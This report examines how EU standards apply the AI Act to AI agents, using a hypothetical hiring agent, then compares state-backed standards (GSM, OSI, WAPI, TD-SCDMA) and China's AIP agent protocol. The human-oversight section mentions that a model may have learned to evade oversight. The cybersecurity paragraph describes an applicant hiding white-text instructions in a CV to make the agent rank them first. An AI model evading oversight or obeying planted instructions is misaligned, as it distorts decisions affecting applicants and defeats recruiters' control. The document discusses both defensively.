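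## How does the European Union use standards to apply its AI law to agents?

European law will require some of the testing and record-keeping that the US government leaves to companies. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The EU's standards supply the technical detail that the law leaves out. The EU hasn't designed a protocol for agents or given them identity codes.

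### From a legal duty to a checkable requirement

The Act requires, for example, that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively. A company can't tell from this whether one reviewer for 400 decisions a day is enough. The EU fills in such details in five steps:

1. *Request*: the European Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards on particular articles of the Act. It made its first AI request in May 2023 and updated it in June 2025. The current request is M/613.
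2. *Drafting*: CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards organisations, write the text in a joint committee, JTC 21.
3. *Enquiry*: national members comment and vote on the draft. According to a newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation, ETUC (2025), the Commission checks each requested standard before this stage.
4. *Publication*: members normally vote again, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
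5. *Citation*: the Commission compares the published standard with the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Companies that follow the standard then have a legal presumption of conformity.

### A hiring agent under the Act

Suppose a software company in Lyon sells an agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants, books interviews and emails rejections. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act has no legal category for agents and classifies AI systems by their use. Screening job applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the company sold the same technology to summarise meetings, it would face only transparency rules.

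The company's first job is risk management. It has to look for risks to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights, and consider how much the agent does on its own. A rejection the agent sends without review is riskier than a ranking that a recruiter reads first. Suppose that in a trial with 500 men and 500 equally qualified women, the agent shortlists 100 men and 70 women. The Act doesn't set an acceptable ratio, but the company would have to find out why the numbers differ (perhaps the agent marks down career breaks) and decide what to do about it.

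Human oversight requires that a recruiter can understand the agent's limits, watch it work and stop it. A recruiter who reviews 400 rejections in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal scholar's worry that such a reviewer becomes a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of catching. To avoid a bottleneck, they suggest pausing only the action that needs approval and whatever depends on it. The agent could then hold one rejection while it books interviews with other candidates. They also warn that a model may have learned during training to evade oversight, even if its instructions forbid this. It would be safer for the email software to block each rejection until the recruiter approves it.

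If an applicant complains about a hiring decision four months later, an investigator needs logs to find out which CV the agent read, how it ranked the applicant, and whether the agent or the recruiter made the decision. Nannini and colleagues also recommend saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, since these may have changed by the time of the complaint.

Cybersecurity is harder because, according to a survey that Nannini and colleagues cite, current defences don't prevent attacks that use only the permissions an agent already has. For example, a job applicant could use white text to hide an instruction in their CV for the agent to rank them first. If the agent can only read and rank CVs, the instruction can't make it delete a rival's file, but it can still distort the ranking.

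The Lyon company can then carry out the conformity assessment itself. Among the uses on the high-risk list, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. Authorities can demand documents and source code later, but before the sale the standards may be the only outside criteria for judging the agent.

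### One standard published, the rest late

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025, and official sources give different dates for the next one. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, gives August 2025, while a presentation from the Council of the EU gives August 2026. Only one of the main standards was ready by either date, and the briefing describes the rest as still in development.

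| Subject | Standard | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent for enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from 15 May to 14 July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
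| Training data | prEN 18284 | In development |

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) give the enquiry dates, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July list, includes the other drafts. The committee has renumbered some drafts, so older articles may use 18229-1 for human oversight as well as logging.

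The published standard is a management standard, so meeting it is weaker evidence that the hiring agent treats applicants fairly than meeting the unfinished standards should be. It also may not yet give a presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it harmonised but doesn't mention a citation in the Official Journal, so a company should check for one before relying on the standard for that presumption.

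To speed up six of the most delayed drafts, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the second vote if the enquiry went well. They aimed to finish by the end of 2026, but they will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

Lawmakers also delayed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. The rules will apply to the hiring agent from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. A company that already sells a system before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until the company significantly changes the system's design. This exemption may not last long for agents, whose developers often replace the underlying model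 within months.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mostly gave Brussels more time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The extra time is still useful if the committee finishes its drafts well before December 2027; otherwise, companies will face the same problem again.

### Where agents fit badly

Even finished standards may not suit agents. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Nannini and colleagues think that choosing among documented tools doesn't count as one, while learning that alters the model might. Gradual drift is harder to classify. Suppose the hiring agent remembers which applicants recruiters prefer, and after six months ranks older people lower. The EU's general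 test for software changes was designed for updates, but nobody has released one in this case.

Drift is also hard to detect. If the agent normally shortlists 20% of applicants, it will pick about 10 out of 50 older applicants in a month, but chance alone will often make that 7 or 13. So a fall in the true rate to 15%, an average of 7.5 people a month, could go unnoticed for some time. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace can't meet the Act's requirements. The July amendment gives developers of hiring agents until December 2027 to build better monitoring.

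A general-purpose agent can become a high-risk system through the way a customer uses it, for example when a manager asks an office assistant to pick the best ten of 200 CVs. An employer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one can take on the legal duties of its provider. Nannini and colleagues advise companies that sell such assistants either to block high-risk uses, in their contracts and in the software, or to design for the strictest rules they can foresee. But under the amended Act, a seller that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses doesn't have to give the employer technical documents or other help, so a small employer could end up with duties it can't fulfil.

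Neither the Act nor the draft standards define "agent", although an international committee is revising its AI vocabulary to include it. The Act's performance measures may be a bigger difficulty. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poorly suited to agents. Accuracy makes sense for a system that reads number plates, but often no answer is correct when a system has to choose the best applicant.

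The Lyon company would also have to work out for itself how European standards relate to international ones. The international management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, deals with risks to the organisation, while EN 18286 deals with risks to people outside it, so a certificate for the first doesn't show that a company meets the second. In cybersecurity, three committees have worked on overlapping documents for AI. Nannini and colleagues found no official table matching their requirements, so a company that sells in Europe and elsewhere must draw up its own and hope regulators accept it.

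The largest gap may be in the rules for agents outside the high-risk list. These agents can fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. But Nannini and colleagues found no EU law that requires the maker of a stand-alone agent of this kind to show, before selling it, that the agent won't cause harm in normal use. A purchasing agent that orders 400 pallets instead of 40 would probably fall into this gap.

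### Influence without leading AI companies

The strongest AI models come from American companies, and the best open ones from Chinese companies. Europe's influence comes mainly from its market. The Act covers AI systems sold in the EU and systems whose output people use there, wherever the companies behind them are based. A Californian company that wants to sell a hiring agent in Germany will have to meet the same requirements as the one in Lyon.

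Whether a company also changes the agent it sells outside Europe depends on how the cost of adding the European safeguards there compares with the cost of maintaining two versions. Suppose a second version costs $1 million a year to maintain, and the agent screens nine million applicants a year outside Europe. If the safeguards cost 10 cents per applicant, using them everywhere adds $900,000, so a single version is cheaper. If they cost 50 cents, that adds $4.5 million, and applicants outside Europe will probably get the version without them. Logging is cheap enough for a company to use everywhere, but human review of every rejection probably isn't.

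The Commission can also deal with the leading companies directly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. This is evidence of the influence of European law, but only weak evidence about European standards. By October the Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing, and was relying on a voluntary code of practice.

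Europe has much less influence over how agents connect. The hiring agent can meet the Act's requirements with MCP, A2A or a protocol of its own, and the companies behind the popular protocols will keep making most of those choices. GSM, Europe's earlier success in mobile phones, had strong European manufacturers behind it. The need for access to the European market will probably affect the records and controls that agents come with, but only after the rules apply and only if the standards require something worthwhile. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's role in writing the standards could weaken the limits on agents.

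### Who decides what is fair?

In the Lyon company's trial, the agent shortlisted women at 70% of the rate for men. If the bias standard allowed any figure above 80%, this agent would fail and one that scored 81% would pass. A private committee would then have decided how much inequality is acceptable. Critics object that this is a question of rights, which engineers and company representatives have no mandate to settle.

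The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* records a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, that the Commission didn't ensure a transparent, inclusive and accountable process. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The EESC, an EU advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups, goes further. It insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards must not regulate workers' rights or working conditions, and a standard for agents used in hiring comes close to doing so.

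The European Commission (2025) replied that consumer groups, trade unions and equality bodies take part in drafting much more than they do for other product rules, and that it is strongly involved itself. It also decides whether to cite each standard. The courts can overrule the Commission, as the EU's top court did in March 2024 when it overturned the Commission's refusal to release harmonised standards to two non-profit organisations (Euronews, 2024). A woman whom the agent rejects can still sue for discrimination, even if the agent meets every standard.

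This reply is right about who has the final say, but that decision comes late. Once a standard is finished and companies are waiting for it, the Commission will find it awkward to reject it. The check before the enquiry helps, but on the fast track a union that objects to the 80% figure may have to wait for the next version. Courts can act only if someone sues, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how the agent ranked everyone else. It would be better for lawmakers to decide how large a gap is acceptable and for the committee to work out how to measure it.

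## Did earlier state-backed standards win markets?

Europe has little say over how AI agents connect, but in the 1980s it designed the standard that most of the world's mobile phones went on to use. Three other government-backed standards did much worse: OSI, a set of computer networking standards that lost to the internet's own protocols; WAPI, China's security standard for wireless networks; and TD-SCDMA, China's 3G mobile standard. State support doesn't guarantee that a standard will win its market. The outcome depends more on when the government acts, what it pays for and how easily buyers can avoid the standard.

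### GSM

In the early 1980s France, Germany and Italy each had their own mobile phone system, and a phone made for one did not work on the others. In 1982 the telecom administrations of 26 European countries set up the Groupe Spécial Mobile (GSM) to design a common digital system. They wanted phones that worked across borders and a market big enough to make equipment cheap (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003, *Standards in wireless telephone networks*). If designing a handset costs €50 million, that adds €500 to each phone when the maker sells 100,000, and €10 when it sells five million.

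In *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation*, Dupuis (2007) recalls that French and German manufacturers proposed their own analogue standard in 1983 to keep out designs from elsewhere. Alcatel later promoted a ready-made digital radio system that worked well but was largely proprietary. The phone operators, who would buy the equipment, preferred a design that the committee developed jointly, and they mostly got it in 1987.

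Two commitments in 1987 created a market for the GSM design. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987) reserved radio frequencies for it. Then, according to Ericsson's *All agreed*, 15 operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum promising that their next networks would use the common standard and open in 1991. Manufacturers now knew that they would have customers, and roughly when. Hillebrand (2007), in *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development*, dates the first ten equipment contracts to autumn 1988 and the first commercial networks to 1992, a year later than promised.

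GSM then spread much further than its designers had expected. By the end of 1993, 70 operators from 48 countries had signed the memorandum, according to Ericsson's *GSM changes everything*. By 2002, GSM had 809 million subscribers in 174 countries and regions, 75% of the world's second-generation (2G) phone users, according to Marukawa (2014), *Diminishing Returns to High-Tech Standards Wars*.

The companies that had helped write the GSM standard did very well. Nokia had 32.4% of the world handset market in 2004, and Motorola, an American company, came second with 14.5%. Outsiders had to pay licence fees of 6% to 10% of a handset's price, or $12 to $20 on a $200 phone, and they struggled to keep up with changes to the technology. The committee had tried to stop any one patent owner from blocking the standard, but Bekkers, Verspagen and Smits found in *Intellectual property rights and standardization*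 that GSM still ended up with many essential patents. Those patents earned a few companies a lot of money and kept later entrants out, according to Bekkers and West (2006) in *The effect of strategic patenting on cumulative innovation in UMTS standardization*.

The United States let its operators choose among several digital systems. Gandal and colleagues are less sure than many people that this was a great failure and GSM a great success. Americans on different systems could still call each other because the networks were interconnected. Competition also gave a chance to CDMA, a design by the American company Qualcomm that handled data better than GSM did. The two main 3G standards, including the one Europe chose, used methods derived from CDMA. If every country had required GSM, CDMA might never have been tried commercially.

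GSM's early start may explain as much of its success as the European mandate does. When the US regulator finished its first auction of frequencies for digital phones in March 1995, every country in Europe already had a GSM operator. Ericsson's success also had several causes, including Swedish government money for research, according to *Effects of Research on Swedish Mobile Telephone Developments* by Arnold, Good and Segerpalm.

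Japan and South Korea help separate these explanations. In 1991 the Japanese government made a single digital design, PDC, the national standard. It held seminars to tell operators elsewhere in Asia that PDC used radio frequencies more efficiently than GSM. PDC had 56 million subscribers by the end of 2002, but no operator outside Japan ever adopted it. Japan had acted early with a good product, but PDC started with one committed country and GSM with thirteen.

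South Korea instead backed a foreign design, CDMA. It made the standard compulsory, and a state research institute developed equipment for it with Korean manufacturers. By 2004 Samsung and LG together had almost 19% of the world handset market, though some of their phones used GSM. A government can apparently build an export industry on a standard that its own companies didn't invent.

The GSM example suggests that a standard spreads when buyers in several countries commit to it before they have invested in something else. China's agent protocol, AIP, is late by that measure, because MCP and A2A had both been out for more than a year when China approved it in May 2026. A promise by banks in five countries to use AIP by a fixed date would resemble the GSM memorandum much more than a promotional campaign in a hundred Chinese cities and districts does. The Korean example suggests that Chinese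 companies could also do well by selling agents that use MCP and A2A.

### OSI and the internet

Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) began in 1977, when British computer industry representatives proposed an ISO committee on computer networks. They wanted computers from different makers to work together and wanted to compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies, as Russell (2013) recounts in *The Internet That Wasn't*.

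The committee divided communication into seven layers, from the physical cable up to applications such as email, so that different groups could work on each layer. But its telephone engineers wanted to set up a connection before sending data, as in a phone call, while its computer scientists wanted to send each packet of data separately. The committee included options for both, which made the standards bigger and harder to implement. A standard with ten yes-or-no options allows 1,024 different versions of a product, and many of those versions may be unable to communicate with each other.

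By the mid-1980s most of the world's large computer companies and many governments supported OSI, including the US government, even though it had funded the rival protocols, TCP/IP, on which the internet runs. In 1986 representatives of 19 federal organisations began choosing a workable subset of OSI, called the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP). According to History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action*, the government published GOSIP in August 1988 and planned to make it a purchasing requirement two years later. One aim stated in NIST's text was to stimulate the development of commercial OSI products. Six other countries, including Japan and the United Kingdom, published their own profiles.

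Agencies complied with GOSIP by buying OSI products, but they didn't use most of them. According to the text listed by GlobalSpec, the rule required agencies to buy OSI capability but let them buy other products too, so an agency could buy both OSI and TCP/IP and switch on only TCP/IP. Observers told Tech Monitor that most of the OSI technology bought under the rule was never unwrapped. Even the corporation set up to test OSI products chose TCP/IP for its own office network in 1987, because its supplier, Sun Microsystems, didn't yet support OSI. Crocker (2022), who managed engineers working on both, recalled on a mailing list that customers in Europe, where support for OSI was strongest, also bought a lot of TCP/IP software.

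The US government dropped the requirement in May 1995, less than five years after it took effect. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) let agencies buy products based on other open standards, including those of the IETF. By Ericsson's count, the internet grew from 10 million users in 1992 to 40 million in 1995, while the purchasing rule still favoured competing standards.

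TCP/IP worked, because its engineers tested prototypes before settling on a specification, and it was free. A company that wanted to build OSI equipment had to buy paper copies of the standards from ISO, one at a time. An IBM engineer told Russell that OSI was much more complete but expensive, while TCP/IP was something "you just have to load".

The US government had backed both sides, so the outcome does not show that the market beat the state. It paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. In January 1983 it required contractors on its research network to switch to TCP/IP to stay connected. The National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency kept funding the internet throughout the 1980s, according to the Internet Hall of Fame (2015). Paying for working software was a much better use of public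 money than requiring agencies to buy products that were barely available.

OSI still had some benefits. Russell credits it with training a generation of network engineers, who went on to start companies and advise governments. X.509, the certificate format that secure websites use today, also came from work on OSI's directory standards.

China seems to have learned part of this lesson, since CESI has released free software for AIP. But China could still repeat the GOSIP mistake. If a state hospital has to buy an agent that supports AIP, the supplier can add that support while the hospital keeps connecting its agents through A2A. An official who counts products that support AIP would record this as a success. Counting the jobs that agents from different companies complete over AIP each month would be harder, but would show whether anyone uses it.

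### WAPI

*WAPI* (Rollins, 2004) reports that China issued two compulsory standards for wireless networks in May 2003. They required a Chinese security method called WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure (WAPI), which was incompatible with the security in ordinary Wi-Fi equipment. Consortium Standards Bulletin reported in 2004 that the Ministry of Information Industry had called Wi-Fi's existing protection, WEP, inadequate. Attackers could indeed break WEP with free software, but the engineering society IEEE was already working on a replacement, 802.11i, which it approved in 2004.

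China also wanted to rely less on foreign technology. The rules would have forced foreign companies to get WAPI through Chinese competitors that the government had chosen, so a foreign chip maker would have had to work closely with a rival to sell anything in China. Cromer (2005), in *China's WAPI Policy*, puts the number of these Chinese competitors at two dozen and doubts that WAPI was clearly more secure than Wi-Fi.

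Foreign companies and the US government both fought China's plan to require WAPI. Intel and Broadcom said they wouldn't make WAPI equipment. In February 2004, the wireless industry asked the Bush administration to take a tougher line, according to *Wi-Fi Leaders Want to Zap Beijing's WAPI* (Mark, 2004). On 21 April, after a day of talks in Washington, Vice Premier Wu Yi agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely (*China Delays Proprietary Wireless Encryption Protocol*, eWeek, 2004). Companies had been due to comply by 1 June.

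China next tried to make WAPI an international standard. At a 2005 meeting, the responsible ISO group declined to discuss WAPI together with 802.11i, and the Chinese delegation blamed "international monopoly forces", according to China Daily (2005). In March 2006, ISO's members rejected WAPI and chose 802.11i, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected* (2006). Vumetric's *ISO rejects China's WAPI wireless security protocol* (2006) reports that opposition had grown partly because of concerns about secrecy. Engineers are wary of security methods they can't inspect, since a hidden flaw could expose every network that uses them.

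WAPI survived in China. After the ISO vote, officials planned to fill the home market with compatible products, according to Government Technology's *China Forges Ahead With Homegrown WAPI Standard Instead of Wi-Fi*. Regulators later approved Wi-Fi phones that also supported WAPI, and Apple added it to iPhones for the Chinese market in 2010. Many people then had phones that supported WAPI, but these phones also worked with ordinary Wi-Fi, so their owners had little reason to use WAPI.

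American pressure stopped the 2004 WAPI requirement before buyers had a chance to choose, so nobody knows what a strict mandate would have achieved. But China could still promote WAPI at home after 2006, where it competed with a security method that already worked everywhere else. WAPI had no clear security advantage, so the owner of a café or an office network had little reason to adopt it.

The Chinese identity code for agents has a better technical case than WAPI did, because MCP and A2A leave a gap in how agents are identified. WAPI's history suggests that China should publish the full specification, let outside experts look for flaws, and let foreign companies register directly. If a foreign company could get a code only through a Chinese competitor, it would have good reason to oppose the whole scheme, including the useful parts.

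### TD-SCDMA

China was already developing another standard, TD-SCDMA, when it issued the WAPI rules. TD-SCDMA had far more funding than WAPI and was accepted as an international standard. The Ministry of Information Industry was protecting Chinese handset makers, whose share of the home market rose from nothing in 1998 to 55% in 2003 and then fell below half. Marukawa says this experience convinced the ministry that China needed to control "core technology". A Chinese 3G standard would also reduce royalties to foreign companies, and in 2002 the broker CLSA thought it could save hundreds of millions of dollars, according to InternetNews' *China's 3G Wireless Ambitions Delayed*.

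A ministry institute developed TD-SCDMA from technology by Siemens and a group of Chinese-American engineers. The ITU recognised it as one of five 3G standards. Most phone systems send and receive on two separate frequencies, but TD-SCDMA switches rapidly between sending and receiving on a single frequency.

Marukawa describes how the ministry supported it:

- It set up a fund of 700 million yuan for manufacturers, who passed the money on as licence fees to Datang, the state-owned company behind the technology.
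- It reserved 155 MHz of radio spectrum for TD-SCDMA, compared with 180 MHz for both foreign standards together.
- It held back all 3G services until TD-SCDMA was ready, so they began in 2009, eight years after the rival W-CDMA standard entered service elsewhere.
- It made China Mobile, by far the largest operator, use TD-SCDMA, though the company preferred W-CDMA.
- It brought in Nokia, Samsung, Siemens and other foreign companies to help develop the technology.

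China Mobile's rivals got the foreign standards. Marukawa's subscriber figures show how much ground it lost:

| End of year | TD-SCDMA subscribers (millions) | Share of China's 3G subscribers | China Mobile's share of 2G subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.4 | 33% | 73% |
| 2010 | 20.7 | 44% | 71% |
| 2011 | 51.2 | 40% | 71% |
| 2012 | 87.9 | 38% | 71% |
| 2013 | 191.6 | 46% | 70% |

If China Mobile had held the same share of 3G as of 2G at the end of 2012, it would have had about 166 million 3G subscribers instead of 88 million. It fell short partly because few handsets worked with TD-SCDMA, while W-CDMA users could choose from many models. The 88 million figure may also overstate the standard's success, since many of China Mobile's 3G customers in 2011 were using fixed-line handsets and no data, according to the news report *China Mobile Pays a Price for Being First*. Operators outside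 China hardly used TD-SCDMA.

China Mobile had spent an estimated 200 billion yuan on TD-SCDMA by the end of 2014, including 188 billion on the network, according to Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014). RCR Wireless News' *RIP* reports that the company had by then decided to phase out the network and concentrate on 4G.

The 200 billion yuan overstates the cost of the policy, because China Mobile would have had to build some 3G network anyway. The policy's drawbacks were whatever China Mobile spent beyond the price of a W-CDMA network, the customers it lost, and the years that everyone in China waited for 3G. The royalty saving was small by comparison. RCR Wireless News puts the total investment at $32 billion, so a 3% increase from using TD-SCDMA would cancel out even a $900 million saving, the top of CLSA's range.

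### Did TD-SCDMA pay off later?

TD-SCDMA's defenders think the money bought skills, patents and bargaining power that China used in 4G and 5G. Like TD-SCDMA, China Mobile's 4G standard, TD-LTE, sends and receives on a single frequency. This time China Mobile looked for foreign partners early and helped set up an international group to promote the technology. By July 2016 the group had 124 member operators, including India's largest, according to TeleGeography's *4G Breaks Through That Great Chinese Wall*. Most 5G networks on mid-range frequencies now work in a similar way, and Huawei is one of the largest owners of 5G patents.

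One sceptic, an engineer called Andy, had worked on TD-SCDMA at Datang and at a chip company. In TechNode's *The TD-SCDMA Drama Who Win and Who Loss* (2011), he says that China got nothing out of it. Datang earned little from royalties. But by then Andy was working on TD-LTE at Huawei, so his career is some evidence for the skills argument, even though he rejected its conclusion.

TD-LTE's success abroad is also hard to credit to China alone. GSMA Intelligence describes TD-LTE and the more common form of 4G as two versions of essentially the same standard. Foreign operators could therefore adopt TD-LTE and still use equipment made for the rest of the market. By October 2013, 23 operators in 18 countries had adopted it, while the more common form had 260 operators in 95 countries by the end of that year. Marukawa found it puzzling that Beijing still favoured its own version when phones could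 use both.

The skills argument seems partly right. Chinese engineers learned from building a whole mobile system, and China had more influence in 4G, when it worked inside a shared standard. But Huawei also learned a great deal from selling GSM and W-CDMA equipment abroad, and it might have become as strong in 5G without TD-SCDMA. Counting the inventors of Chinese 4G and 5G patents who had earlier worked on TD-SCDMA would give a better idea of how much that project contributed. Even if there were many, it wouldn't follow that forcing China's largest operator to use the technology was a sensible way to train them.

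AIP could leave a similar legacy at much lower cost. Its drafters are learning how to design identity systems and directories for agents, and they could use that knowledge in an international standard even if few foreigners adopt AIP and Beijing doesn't force any company to use it. If Beijing made China's largest technology companies use only AIP, those companies could lose customers to rivals that support more protocols, as China Mobile did when it had too few handsets to offer.

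### Why GSM won

| | GSM | OSI | WAPI | TD-SCDMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Buyers committed before rivals had digital networks | Products arrived after TCP/IP was in use | Wi-Fi was already spreading | Eight years behind W-CDMA |
| Product | Phones worked across borders | Thorough, but complex and costly | No clear gain in security | Too few handsets |
| Foreign firms | Could take part or buy licences | Could join the committees | Needed a chosen Chinese partner | Helped develop it |
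| Home market | 13 countries at the start | Government agencies in several countries | China | China's largest operator |
| Patents | Valuable to a few companies | Not the main obstacle | Proprietary technology | Earned Datang little |

A large home market helped these standards less than governments hoped. China was the world's fastest-growing wireless market when it announced WAPI, and chip makers still refused to make the equipment. China Mobile had more than 500 million GSM customers at the end of 2009, the year its TD-SCDMA service began, but most of them stayed on GSM for years.

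Openness to foreign firms helps but isn't enough either. WAPI was the most closed of the four and stalled at its first trade dispute. OSI was open to almost anyone, and its committees spent years accommodating every participant. GSM's members also disagreed, but the operators had promised to open networks by a set date, so they had a strong reason to settle their disputes.

Patents look more like a reward for a standard's success than a cause of it. GSM's patents became valuable because operators around the world adopted GSM for other reasons. Datang also owned the core patents in its standard, but they were worth little without foreign customers. Patents are even less likely to help an agent protocol, because MCP and A2A are free to use and a royalty on AIP would give developers a reason to avoid it.

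Four cases can't show how much each condition matters, especially since GSM had almost all of them. Timing and a working product seem to matter most, because OSI and TD-SCDMA had strong government support and still suffered badly from being late. AIP is late for messages and tool calls, where developers already have protocols that work, but early for identity, where no standard has won yet.

### Adapters, phones and gateways

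Marukawa argues that governments and companies fight hardest over a standard when the market is large and switching from one design to another is costly. Marukawa gives the example of electrical plugs. The world uses fourteen types, but hardly anyone campaigns to reduce the number because travellers can buy cheap adapters. In the early days of mobile phones, switching meant buying a new phone and getting a new number. By 2013 a single handset could use five kinds of network, and its owner didn't need to know which one was carrying a call. Apple was by then selling far more smartphones than Nokia, even though Nokia had helped write most of the mobile standards and Apple had helped develop none.

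Switching standards should be easier for agents than it was for phone networks. If a mobile operator has 10,000 masts and new radio equipment costs ¥100,000 for each, changing standards costs ¥1 billion, not counting customers' new phones. A company with 50 agents can use a single software gateway to translate between AIP and A2A. If the gateway costs ¥200,000, that is ¥4,000 per agent. When switching is this cheap, a government has less to gain or lose from whether its message format wins. Lock-in, which makes early choices risky in other technologies, should also be weaker.

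In the 1980s the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, built a gateway that translated between TCP/IP and OSI. A bureau official hoped it would push TCP/IP users "gently, in the direction of OSI". But a gateway also lets people keep their current system, since they can reach users of the other one without adopting it. A gateway between AIP and A2A could help AIP spread by making it less risky to try, or it could remove the main reason to switch.

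A gateway can translate only what both protocols can express. If AIP lets an agent send one message to a whole group and A2A has only one-to-one tasks, the gateway has to copy the message to each agent and keep track of the replies. Every new version of either protocol can also break the translation, so someone has to keep paying for repairs.

Identity is harder to translate than messages. When the pump maker's agent signs an order, the signature covers that exact message. A gateway that rewrites the order in another format makes the signature invalid, so it has to sign the new version itself. The foundry then has to trust the gateway as well as the pump maker, and anyone who broke into the gateway could place orders in the name of every company that used it. The gateway could attach the original message and signature, but then the foundry would need software that understood both protocols,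 which the gateway was meant to make unnecessary.

A gateway cannot give an agent an identity code that a registration service has refused to issue. If Chinese customers must deal only with registered agents, a foreign company has to register or work through a Chinese company that is already registered. Switching registries could also mean proving the company's identity again, replacing its agents' credentials and losing any record of good conduct attached to the old code. The history of phone networks is therefore still a fairly good guide to registries, and a country that gets many foreign companies to register early could keep them for a long time.

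## How does a national agent standard gain force abroad?

China can order companies at home to use its agent standard, but abroad it needs someone to choose it. Suppose a port in South-East Asia wants AI agents to book berths, cranes and trucks. China's protocol, AIP, could reach the port by several routes:

- *International adoption*: the ITU, ISO or IEC publishes a standard based on AIP, and the port's government writes it into a regulation.
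- *Open source*: the port's programmers download free software that uses AIP.
- *Exports*: a Chinese company builds the port's systems, and AIP comes with them.
- *Recognition*: the government agrees to accept Chinese identity codes or test certificates.
- *Market access*: Chinese shipping companies deal only with registered agents, so the port registers its own.

The port's programmers might compare AIP with A2A if they were choosing free software, but on the other routes somebody else largely makes the choice.

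### From proposal to international standard

At the ITU, a government or member company sends a proposal to a study group, a committee that covers a field such as security or future networks. If the group accepts the topic, editors write a draft and members comment on it. A draft without policy or regulatory implications then takes the faster of two approval routes, which ITU (2025) calls the Alternative Approval Process. Once the study group consents to the draft, members have four weeks to comment. If nobody makes a substantive comment, the draft becomes an ITU Recommendation without a vote.

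Texts that affect policy take the slower, traditional route. The ITU consults all its member governments, and at least 70% of those that reply must agree to consider the draft. The draft then passes at the next meeting only if no government present opposes it. Some drafts fail on this route, such as Q.5057, which ITU members did not approve after a consultation in 2026. A government can also ask to move a draft from the fast route to the traditional one, as Russia did that summer with a text on quantum cryptography, according to ITU's *Last meeting results on Recommendations, Supplements and technical reports* (2026).

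The ITU can therefore quickly approve a list of what agent platforms should be able to do. Because the ITU treats numbering as a policy matter, a worldwide numbering plan for agents would probably have to take the slow route, where one determined government could hold it up.

ISO and IEC take longer. Under ISO's general rules, a new project needs the support of two-thirds of the committee members who vote, and four or five countries must promise to provide experts. Those experts write a draft, the committee comments, and then the national bodies vote. This usually takes 18 months to three years. In the committee that ISO and IEC share for information technology, a national body can save time by submitting an existing standard directly to the national bodies' vote. China submitted WAPI, its wireless security standard, this way, and the national bodies rejected it in 2006.

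The IETF and W3C ask for more evidence that a design works than the ITU and ISO do. A draft posted at the IETF expires after six months unless its authors renew it, and it advances only if IETF participants take it up. The highest grade of IETF standard requires at least two independent implementations that work together, and W3C asks for something similar before final approval. The ITU and ISO have no such general requirement, so they can approve a design that nobody has built.

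Some of the IETF's current work overlaps with China's identity code but doesn't need a national registry. Flanagan describes a group called Web Bot Auth, which is developing a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites cryptographically. Another group, AIPREF, is working on how publishers can state whether AI systems may use their content, but it leaves enforcement to others.

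W3C has a community group on agent protocols, with a scope close to AIP's. It covers how agents find each other, describe their abilities, prove their identities and agree to work together. W3C's *AI Agent Protocol CG Project Progress* describes an identity method that relies on existing web infrastructure instead of a central code. However, anyone can join a community group, and its reports are not W3C standards.

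Chinese companies work in these forums too. In July 2026 engineers at ZTE and China Telecom posted an IETF draft on agents in future 6G mobile networks, *Multiple Agents Collaboration in 6G Network* (Shuang and Menghan, 2026). It argues that the IETF and 3GPP, the body that writes mobile network standards, are solving different problems even though both discuss how agents find and authorise each other. It aims to identify where 6G will depend on IETF protocols rather than replace them.

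### Why the WTO makes international standards matter

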